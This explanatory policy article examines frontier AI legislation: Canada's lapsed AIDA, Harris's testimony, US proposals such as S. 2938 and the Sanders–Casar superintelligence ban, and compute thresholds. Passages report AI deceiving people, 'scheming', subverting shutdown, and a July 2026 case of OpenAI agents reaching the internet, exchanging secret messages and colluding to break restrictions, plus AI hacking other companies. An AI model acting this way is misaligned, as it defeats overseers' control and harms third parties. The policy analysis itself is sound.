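# Frontier AI legislation: banning extreme-risk systems, regulating open release, and liability for stolen models

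## What were lawmakers asked to change?

Frontier AI legislation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, rather than AI in general or particular uses of it. Three proposals recur in debates about it: banning systems that pose extreme risks, restricting the free publication of dangerously powerful models, and making developers responsible for a model while it is still in the laboratory, where someone might steal it. On 5 December 2023, Jérémie Harris put all three in a five-minute statement to the Canadian House of Commons industry committee, which was studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27. Harris is a co-founder of Gladstone AI, an AI safety company that works with researchers at the leading labs and with the US national security community.

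A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Training produces a large set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access only through its own service or a licensed host, so it can watch for misuse, turn a customer away or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model ("open source" in most bills) lets anyone download the weights and has no such control over the copies. People who download a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on material they choose, and this can add abilities or remove safeguards.

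A law can apply when someone trains a model (development) or offers or publishes it (release), or when an employer, a hospital or a criminal uses it. Much of the disagreement over AIDA was about which of these stages to regulate.

### What Harris asked for

Harris argued for a ban partly because, he told the committee, nobody knew how to forecast which abilities would appear as developers trained models with more computing power. He said even the OpenAI researchers who built GPT-4 had no idea it would be able to deceive people or find security holes on its own. Labs were telling Gladstone to expect AI capable of catastrophic malware attacks, and of supporting bioweapon design, within a few years. AIDA would not come into force until 2026, and he expected developers to have scaled frontier systems up hundreds or thousands of times by then. So he wanted the law to set a level of capability,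 and therefore of computing power, above which nobody could develop a model "unless and until" they proved it would lack certain dangerous capabilities.

In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 101* (2023), Liberal member Ryan Turnbull called this a blanket ban, and Harris corrected him. The prohibition would last only until developers could predict what their models would do, and Harris hoped it would push them to work out how. But if nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do, nobody can prove in advance what it won't be able to do. Until developers can make such predictions, the conditional ban would work much like a blanket one.

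Turnbull also doubted that computing power could be the key predictor of risk. Harris largely agreed that it was not that simple, but called compute the best single indicator available. He said that better algorithms would get more out of the same amount of compute, and advised Parliament to let regulators set the threshold because it would change quickly. He added that models trained on biological sequence data needed a lower threshold because they would learn dangerous skills with less compute. Jean-François Gagné, founder of the Canadian company Element AI, said that a developer could make a model perform like one ten times its size by using a lot of compute when it runs, rather than when it trains.

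On open release, Harris said that AIDA, as he read it, would have allowed him to train a model that designs and carries out crippling malware attacks automatically, and then to post it for anyone to download. He argued that if it is illegal to publish instructions for a bioweapon, it should be illegal to publish a model that will generate the same instructions for a few hundred dollars. The comparison is strongest for a model that does little else. A general-purpose model that could produce such instructions also has many harmless uses, and banning its publication would mean losing those too.

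When asked whether the bill would frighten bad actors, Gagné said they would take their model to the country next door and put it on the internet. Harris did not dispute that models cross borders, but he saw this as a reason to legislate. He argued that everyone lives in one internet ecosystem and that Canada could hardly ask adversaries to adopt rules it had not adopted itself.

Harris also recommended that AIDA "explicitly address the research and development phase". He argued that powerful models become targets for theft by states and others as soon as development begins, and that the risks of accidents and loss of control grow as a model gains abilities during development. He said developers should "bear responsibility" for building their systems safely as well as for deploying them safely. When a member later asked whether the law should require a compliance audit before a system reaches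 the market, he said yes. Citing first-hand experience in certain contexts, he said the leading labs lacked the resources to withstand a sustained campaign by state attackers to extract their models, so there had to be "some level of responsibility prior to deployment".

Holding developers responsible can mean requiring them to guard a model, which a regulator can enforce whether or not anyone steals it, or making them liable to the victims if a thief uses it to hurt people. At the hearing, Harris asked for a duty to develop safely and did not propose that developers pay for what thieves do. He referred the committee to a written submission for Gladstone's full recommendations.

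AIDA would have been poorly suited to compensating people anyway. Jennifer Quaid, a University of Ottawa law professor who testified the same afternoon, pointed out that the bill relied on enforcement by the state alone, and wondered whether to add private rights of action, which would let the people harmed sue. She also noted that courts treat regulatory requirements as a baseline for what a reasonably prudent person would do. A regulatory duty to protect model weights could therefore affect a civil suit, even though it wasn't written for that purpose.

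Despite these criticisms, Harris wanted the bill to pass. He thought it "significantly better than nothing" and worried more about having no law at all in 2026 than about the bill's gaps.

### What the bill covered

The government tabled AIDA in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Its duties applied mainly to people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. The Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* criticized the bill for leaving the definition of that term to later regulations. Those responsible for a high-impact system had to notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm, according to the law firm BLG (2022). The bill defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. A separate part of the bill prohibited certain conduct that might result in serious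 harm.

On 28 November 2023, a week before Harris spoke, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee a set of amendments that rewrote much of this. The new text from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, defined a high-impact system by its intended use and listed seven classes of use in a schedule:

- employment decisions
- decisions about providing services to individuals
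- biometric identification, and the assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- assistance to police

The list covers areas where AI can treat people unfairly or damage their health. A model that writes malware or helps design a pathogen does not fit naturally into any of them, though Cabinet could add to the list by regulation.

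Such a model was more likely to come under the new rules for general-purpose systems, which the amendments defined as systems designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields. Before making one available for the first time, a developer would have had to assess the potential harm from any reasonably foreseeable use, introduce and test mitigation measures, and have a qualified third party assess its compliance. The operator would then have had to monitor the system. If it caused serious harm, or if the safeguards against such harm proved ineffective, the operator would have had to stop it until the problem was fixed and report to a new AI and Data Commissioner. The minister could also have ordered a shutdown if there was a risk of imminent and serious harm. Harris singled out the general-purpose rules and the shutdown provisions as "really good".

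The amendments required developers to complete certain steps before release, but they did not amount to his ban because they set no level of capability at which development or release became unlawful.

Nor did they reach the laboratory. A new section 5.1 confined the regulatory duties to systems and models "made available in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce", and to the running of systems used in such trade. The department's guide to the amendments drew out the consequence. Developers should take the key steps throughout a system's life, but they would not have to demonstrate compliance before putting it on the market, "such as during research and development". Suppose a company had finished training a dangerous model and was still testing it on its own servers. It would have owed the commissioner nothing yet under these rules, and if a foreign intelligence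 service copied the weights that week, it would have copied them before any duty fell due. (A company that put the model to work inside its own cross-border business might have counted as an operator.)

The constitution was part of the reason for the limit. Quaid reminded the committee that the bill rested on the federal powers over criminal law and over interprovincial and international trade. Research that stays inside one company's building in one province does not clearly fall under the trade power.

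It is less clear whether a model given away for free would also have fallen outside the amendments, which did not exempt open-source models by name. Posting weights on a public website arguably makes them available in the course of trade, particularly if the publisher is a large company with a commercial motive, but a hobbyist or a university giving weights away is arguably not trading.

The amendments also treated a "machine learning model" separately from a finished "system". The duties for a model on its own applied only if someone made it available for incorporation into a high-impact system, and the only risk mentioned in those duties was biased output. Downloadable weights might well have counted as a model rather than a system.

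Readers of the bill disagreed about whether it restricted open release, and the courts never had to decide. Harris thought that the bill would allow open release. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, read the same amendments and concluded that they would "ensnare" open-source developers, researchers and data scientists along with everyone else. Meta, which publishes open-weight models, asked the committee to add an exception for research and open-source systems, presumably because its lawyers feared that the bill applied to them.

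Even on the broad reading, the rules suited closed models better. An operator can stop a system it runs, but a developer can't stop copies on other people's machines. The amendments also treated a substantially modified system as a new one and placed responsibility on whoever controlled the change. That is usually a known customer when the model is closed, but it could be an anonymous person who has fine-tuned the safeguards away when the model is open.

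### Attempts to close the gaps, and the objections

AI Governance & Safety Canada's *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) was the most direct attempt to fix the amended text. The non-profit's brief, sent to the committee on 1 March, welcomed most of the amendments and urged members not to wait for another bill. But it called the bill's restriction to marketed systems a key weakness that Canada should not copy from the EU's AI Act. The risks that worried the group, such as weaponisation and loss of control, arise during research and development, before there is a product.

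Its main remedy was to list capabilities in the schedule as well as uses. Its examples were unprompted self-modification and active deception, which it described as dangerous whatever anyone intends to do with the system. This would have brought the law closer to Harris's concern without a compute threshold, but someone would still have had to define "active deception" and test for it.

The group also asked the committee to remove what it called the bill's exemption for open source, along with those for government, national security and political parties. It conceded that open-source development and misuse are inherently difficult to regulate, and proposed strengthening the general offences part of AIDA to "simply ban the worst offences". That part was a sensible choice because section 5.1 limited only the part containing the regulatory duties.

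Its last request was that the law specify which individual in a company is legally liable. As in Quebec's privacy law, this would be the person with the highest authority, who could delegate the role. The rule would give regulators someone to pursue, but it leaves open whether that person is liable for a theft.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI regulation and a member of the government's AI advisory council, made a milder proposal. She wanted Parliament to enact AIDA quickly and create a registry for large AI models. With a registry, the government would at least know which models exist.

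Industry objected that the bill already imposed too much, and on the wrong companies. Cohere, a Toronto model developer, argued in its *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) that third-party assessments of complex models are expensive and need experts who are in short supply, and that only systems posing significant risks should have to undergo them. Harris had addressed the cost argument at the hearing. He estimated that GPT-4 took between $40 million and $150 million of computing power to train, and said that anyone who could afford that could afford "a little auditing". That answers the objection for frontier developers, but not for a small firm whose modest chatbot also met the definition of a general-purpose system, and the amendments made no distinction by size or danger in deciding who needed an assessment.

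Cohere also wanted most of the duties to fall on the businesses that deploy a model, because they know where it will be used and often fine-tune it in ways that change its risks. Adrian Schauer, who runs a home care software company, had made a similar case at the December hearing. He warned that rules written for the model to prevent biased policing could cause harm in health care or transport. The argument is fairly persuasive for bias, which was also the subject of the research Cohere cited. That research found that fixes made to a model do not reliably carry over to the products built on it.

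The argument for regulating AI by use is much less persuasive for the ability to write malware, which a model has wherever it is used. Harris replied to Schauer that no one can list every application of a general-purpose model, so regulating the extreme risks one use at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole". He accepted regulation by use for everything else.

Sookman's objections were more about lawmaking. The amendments left nearly all the important obligations to future regulations, with no principles to guide them, so Parliament would be voting without knowing what the law would require. They also differed from the EU's approach, which planned to reserve heavier duties for general-purpose models with systemic risks, initially those trained with more than 10^25 operations. This criticism is compatible with Harris's, because a bill can burden thousands of ordinary systems and still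 lack specific rules for the few that might be catastrophic. The amended AIDA arguably did both. Cohere also wanted the heaviest obligations confined to the riskiest models, but neither Cohere nor Sookman wanted a prohibition.

Others doubted that Canada should pass broad AI legislation at all. ITIF, a Washington think tank, favoured strengthening existing laws to address specific risks in its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), and cited a finding that only 3.1 percent of Canadian businesses had adopted AI. Sookman (2024) advised waiting to follow the United States, the United Kingdom and other large trading partners. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, instead worried that industry and government would push a deeply flawed bill through without proper consultation. It offered amendments but said it did not believe AIDA could be fixed.

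### What became of AIDA

The bill lapsed without a final vote when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, blame its failure on delays caused by a series of missed opportunities.

A revival looks unlikely. In March 2026 the law professor Teresa Scassa told the committee that the signals against one now seemed clear (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*). She said Canada does have rules that touch AI, including privacy law, a directive on automated decisions in the federal public service, and a good deal of guidance from regulators, much of it voluntary. None of the rules she listed limits a model's capabilities, restricts the publication of weights or governs a lab's unreleased models. In June the legal clinic CIPPIC's *Toward a Framework for Rights-Based AI Regulation in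 Canada* (2026) was still urging the committee to recommend a framework. The same month the AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the government's strategy to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2026). He called the government "team pragmatic" and placed it between "team pompom", who think any regulation might hurt the economy, and "team pitchfork", who want to stop AI altogether.

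## What would a ban on extreme-risk systems forbid?

Harris described his ban to the Canadian committee in a few sentences, and nobody turned it into a clause of AIDA. American legislators have since written prohibitions into several bills. One bill could send people to prison for keeping a copy of a model. Another would let a company release a model that did badly on every federal test, provided the company had taken part in the tests. The bills differ in which act they forbid, how they identify dangerous systems, who has to prove what, whether the prohibition can end, and the penalties for violating it.

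### The forbidden act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would forbid only release. Under the bill, a developer deploys a system when it releases it, sells it or gives access to it "outside the custody of the developer", which includes publishing it as open source. A company that keeps a model in-house and uses it for its own research has not deployed it.

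The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act reaches much further. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, as well as any system that displays even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to it. According to Del Schlangen in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a precursor system, internally or externally. The ban on funding would cover investors, and the ban on possession would cover anyone who holds a copy, which could include a company that finished training before the law passed or a student who downloaded the weights last year.

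Supporters care about internal use because many of them most fear AI systems that design better AI systems, and that work would happen inside a lab. A law that applies only at release would not cover it. Such work may already have begun in a modest way. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

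In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted a model bill that would have required separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment, all from a new federal agency.

Lawmakers can also forbid an input to AI development. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new AI data centers. Inspectors can find a data center far more easily than they can measure what a model can do. But one data center might run both a dangerous model and a hospital's appointment system, and a moratorium on construction would leave existing data centers running.

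### The trigger

Compute is a practical trigger because the developer has to buy or rent the machines, and so knows the figure before training starts. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on systems at 10^25 or more, a threshold ten times lower, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Hawley and Blumenthal also made their threshold hard to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Harris had wanted regulators to set the number because it would go out of date quickly.

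A capability trigger targets danger directly, while compute is only a rough guide to it. But if a law forbids training a system that can design a pathogen, and nobody can tell whether a system can do that until after training, a developer won't know it has broken the law until it has already done so. Harris avoided this problem by translating his capability level into compute. Sanders and Casar added the precursor traits, which should appear before superintelligence does, though a developer may still discover them only once it has a working model.

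Other drafters have tried to define the harm. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, as their legislatures first passed them, prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In Britain, ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence, restrict its precursors and start the government on treaty negotiations. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a private member's bill along these lines that covers systems able to do serious damage to the country's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. A system could beat every human at chess, law and chemistry without meeting that test, so it is less likely to catch a model merely for being clever. But somebody has to predict how a model would fare against the police, the courts and the army, and no laboratory test comes close to measuring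 that. (The bill is also unlikely to pass, since private members' bills rarely do.)

### Proof, exit and punishment

Harris put the burden of proof on developers, while Sanders and Casar may have put it on the government at first. A permanent ban that carries prison terms is a criminal law, so prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular system met the definition, presumably against the developer's own expert witnesses. The burden would shift to developers once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running. They would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

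S. 2938 requires developers to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe. The department collects data on how likely the system is to cause incidents such as loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, or "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate it, and then gives the developer a report. The bill sets no standard that the results must meet, so a developer could release a model immediately after an alarming report and still comply.

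The purpose clause shows that the sponsors wanted evidence on which Congress could base later rules, and they used the ban on release to make companies take part. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, covering certification and licensing. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to and including nationalization. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office describes a program with the same name in her own draft legislation, so the idea has some support among Republicans.

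Calls for a pause have usually included terms for ending it. The open letter of March 2023 asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how many dissenters it would take to keep the ban in place. A summary of the data center bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both the letter and the statement.

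Only another Act of Congress could end Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence. Their pause on advanced systems would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on politics as well as safety. If the Senate refused to confirm a secretary, or Congress refused to fund the department, the pause could last for years longer without a vote to extend it. The Center for AI Policy's draft sorted systems into four tiers of concern, with the second starting at 10^24 operations. It would have banned building or deploying any system in the top tier, but it left the agency to decide later which systems belonged there.

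S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution, for companies. They compare these penalties with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

| Proposal | Forbidden act | Trigger | What would make the act lawful |
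|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, 2023 | Development | Capability, translated into compute | The developer's proof that the dangerous abilities will be absent |
| Center for AI Policy draft, 2024 | Activities without the required permit | Tier of concern | A permit, except in the top tier |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Release outside the developer's custody | More than 10^26 operations | Taking part in federal testing, whatever the result |
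| Sanders and Casar, permanent ban | Development and deployment; for precursor systems, also possession and funding | Capability | Only a new Act of Congress |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Development | 10^25 operations or more | New federal rules, then a charter and approval |

### How the Sanders and Casar definition changed

The summary that the sponsors released on 3 September defined artificial superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could easily be modified to reach that level. The definition also covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

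By 23 September the first part was narrower. Stan reported that a system now had to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, also described a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The second part now mentioned humanity's destruction as well as its disempowerment.

Dropping the word "match" narrows the definition. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what the industry means by artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day the summary came out, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. By his description, Astra arguably met the summary's definition of superintelligence. The later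 definition requires more than AGI, which fits the usual meaning of superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar seem to have taken much of their language from S. 2938, which also refers to AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, though across "most domains or tasks". To count as superintelligence under S. 2938, a system must also be able to work on its own for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, and have the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. S. 2938 uses this definition only to tell the Energy Department what to look out for, not to forbid anything, whereas Sanders and Casar attached prison terms to a shorter version.

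Changing "match" to "exceed" still leaves open which humans a system is compared with. The threshold would be very different for a typical adult, a specialist in each field and the best person alive. The Statement on Superintelligence concerned systems that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is a much higher bar than beating an average person at most of them.

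### One model under each definition

Heron is an imaginary model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. On a set of 100 desk-based tasks, it does better than a typical office worker on 60, about as well on 20 and worse on the rest. It finds security holes in software, and it can take a machine-learning experiment from idea to write-up while an engineer checks the work. Its developer hasn't released it, but staff use it every day.

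Under Harris's proposal, Heron's treatment would have depended on the regulator's threshold. If the threshold had been 10^25, the developer would have had to prove before training that Heron would lack certain dangerous abilities. Heron turned out to be good at finding security holes, so either the proof would have failed and Heron would not exist, or the regulator would have accepted an incorrect proof.

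S. 2938 would not apply to Heron, which falls below 10^26 operations. The developer could sell it or post the weights online without telling anyone. If Heron had used 2 × 10^26 operations, the developer would have to enter the testing program but could keep using Heron internally and could release it regardless of the test results.

Under the 3 September summary, Heron would probably count as a superintelligence, and the new agency would supervise its destruction. It matches or exceeds the office worker on 80 of 100 tasks, which most people would call a broad range. Its status is less clear under the 23 September wording. Heron exceeds the office worker on 60 tasks, which is most of them, but it might exceed a specialist on only 15. The answer also depends on who chose the 100 tasks.

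That argument would hardly matter, though, because the bill's first precursor trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Heron runs experiments, so it very likely has that trait, and its developer would break the law by keeping the weights on a disk. The pause would separately stop further work on Heron, which is above 10^25.

The British definition would probably not cover Heron, because finding security holes falls far short of neutralising a government. The restrictions on precursors might still apply.

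### Would it outlaw models already on sale?

Schlangen's main complaint in Reason is that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalize AI that people use today. The complaint is fairly weak against the revised definition of superintelligence, unless a court used the average person as the standard of comparison. It is strong against the precursor clause. The sponsors' press release introducing the bill said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill's list of forbidden traits includes both abilities. Schlangen allowed that people could debate whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but pointed out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

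The list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that bluffs well at poker. A sensible judge would probably exempt that chatbot by reading the list in light of the general definition, which covers characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It is harder to see how the judge could exempt a model that does AI research.

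Perhaps the sponsors don't regard this as a mistake. Casar was talking about existing models when he said "Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control" in the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But someone could easily support preventing superintelligence without supporting the withdrawal of today's leading models. The September summary suggested a gentler course, in which the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Giving developers time to make these repairs would address much of Schlangen's objection, at least for capabilities they know how to remove.

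### The case for prohibition

Most regulation responds to defects after they are found, through product recalls and compensation for the injured. Supporters of a ban argue that this is no use if the first serious failure can't be undone. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, endorsed the bill, saying that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in Fortune that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His argument is easier to defend because it requires only that catastrophe be a real possibility, not the most likely outcome.

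Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, responded in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that many of the direst risks "remain speculative" while the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible. He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development. "Speculative" is a fair description of extinction, which has no track record, but less so of losing control of AI systems.

Supporters of a ban can point to actual incidents. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the restrictions on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI hacked into other companies' systems. A senator's press release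 is selective, but these companies are among the best-resourced developers in the world, and their methods for controlling present models didn't work reliably. That is good evidence against letting developers judge for themselves when a much more capable system is safe, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because mandatory containment standards or the testing in S. 2938 would also address these failures.

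Supporters also argue that companies can't stop on their own. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and one of them may build the dangerous system anyway. Sanders' office quoted earlier promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to "pause the scaling" if their technology outran their safeguards, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". A law would bind all the American companies at once, so none would lose ground to another by obeying. This is probably the best argument for legislation of some kind, and it explains why employees of the companies signed on, but it doesn't apply to competition from foreign companies.

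### The case against, and the replies

Vagueness is a worse fault in a criminal law than in most others. People need to know before they act whether they risk prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't tell them. Schlangen wrote that the Sanders and Casar penalties also cover reckless violations. Broadly speaking, a person is reckless when they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway, and every frontier developer knows that its next model may be better at AI research than the last. The comparison with nuclear weapons fails here because a developer may have to build and test a model to learn whether it is banned, whereas a bomb maker knows from the start. Drafters could avoid vagueness by setting a compute threshold, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. They could also let an expert agency publish tests and punish only those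 who ignore the results, though this would take time and require good tests.

Castro also argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that a sweeping ban would deny Americans much of that on the basis of predictions. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs too. His reply works for specialised systems, such as a modest model that predicts how proteins fold, but less well for the large general-purpose models that the pause would freeze and the precursor clause might remove. A pause would delay those models' benefits, while a permanent ban would rule out any benefits that only superintelligence could provide. Someone who accepts the argument from irreversibility will think these losses are justified.

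Castro also said that China will not stop just because the United States does, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". President Trump put it more bluntly at the United Nations in September, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." The obvious reply is that a country does not win by building a superintelligence first if nobody can control it. Trump also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", which, if true, leaves some room to slow down.

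Neither reply fully answers Castro's point. If another country would build the system a few years later anyway, an American ban would do little more than delay it, and the ban's value would depend on what people did with the extra time. Sanders and Casar would use it to seek international agreements and apply export controls, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping. ControlAI likewise calls a domestic prohibition "a first step toward an international agreement". But the American pause would not depend on reaching such an agreement first, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to that. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump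 and Xi.

The Associated Press reported that the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both it and S. 2938 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to his bill with Sanders, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

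## Can a regulator tell which systems are too dangerous?

A regulator enforcing any of these bans would have to measure some property of a model. Training compute is the easiest to measure, and anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate it on paper.

### Counting operations

For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

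A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, which is over every threshold mentioned so far. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to 6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

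A regulator can check the developer's figure for training compute against the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, and more in practice because chips run well below their rated speed. Buying or renting that much hardware leaves invoices, and a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model.

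Developers and regulators can still disagree somewhat about what compute to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the compute a developer spends generating private training data, even data it discards, but exclude failed experiments. They also accept any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. For the model at 9 × 10^24, that means a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, which includes the threshold. This margin would matter a great deal if crossing the threshold were a crime, though it hardly matters if the developer just has to notify a regulator.

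### Why compute tracks danger poorly

More compute tends to produce a more capable model with a given training method, but methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slow end of that wide range, and in about seven months at the fast end. A regulator could keep lowering its compute threshold, but it would then cover more and more companies, and eventually dangerous models might need so few chips that nobody could monitor everyone who had enough to train one.

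Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer get around the count more quickly. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, then train a small one on its outputs with a hundredth as many. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the small model's total need not include the compute that trained the large one. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it may be far more capable than other models with the same total.

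Developers can also spend compute when a model runs, as Gagné told the Canadian committee. They can let it reason at length, or have it attempt a problem many times and combine the answers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes one such technique that helped a four-billion-parameter model, small enough for a good laptop, match o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. The paper says this approach has limits. Measuring the compute used to run a model wouldn't solve the problem for long, because better algorithms reduce that figure too, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out.

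The researcher Sara Hooker has called hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, but they think Hooker's criticism overlooks the purpose of the thresholds. They would use compute as a first filter to decide which models a regulator should examine, then base the choice of safety measures on better evidence. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that laws use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

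This seems right, and it favours some bills over others. S. 2938 uses its threshold only as a filter to select models for testing, whereas the Sanders and Casar pause makes work above its threshold unlawful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against letting compute directly settle high-stakes decisions, and whether a model may exist is such a decision. The sponsors could reply that their pause is a precaution until better rules arrive. Heim and Koessler do allow precautions based on compute, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

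### Testing for dangerous abilities

Once a model exists, a regulator can test it directly. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers pick a kind of harm, such as a cyberattack, and build tasks that an attacker would have to complete. They give the model tools, a limit on the number of tokens it can use, and software that lets it work through many steps by itself. They usually switch off at least some of the safeguards that make it refuse, to learn what it could do for someone who got past them. Since results vary, they run each task several times and compare the success rate with that of earlier models or human experts.

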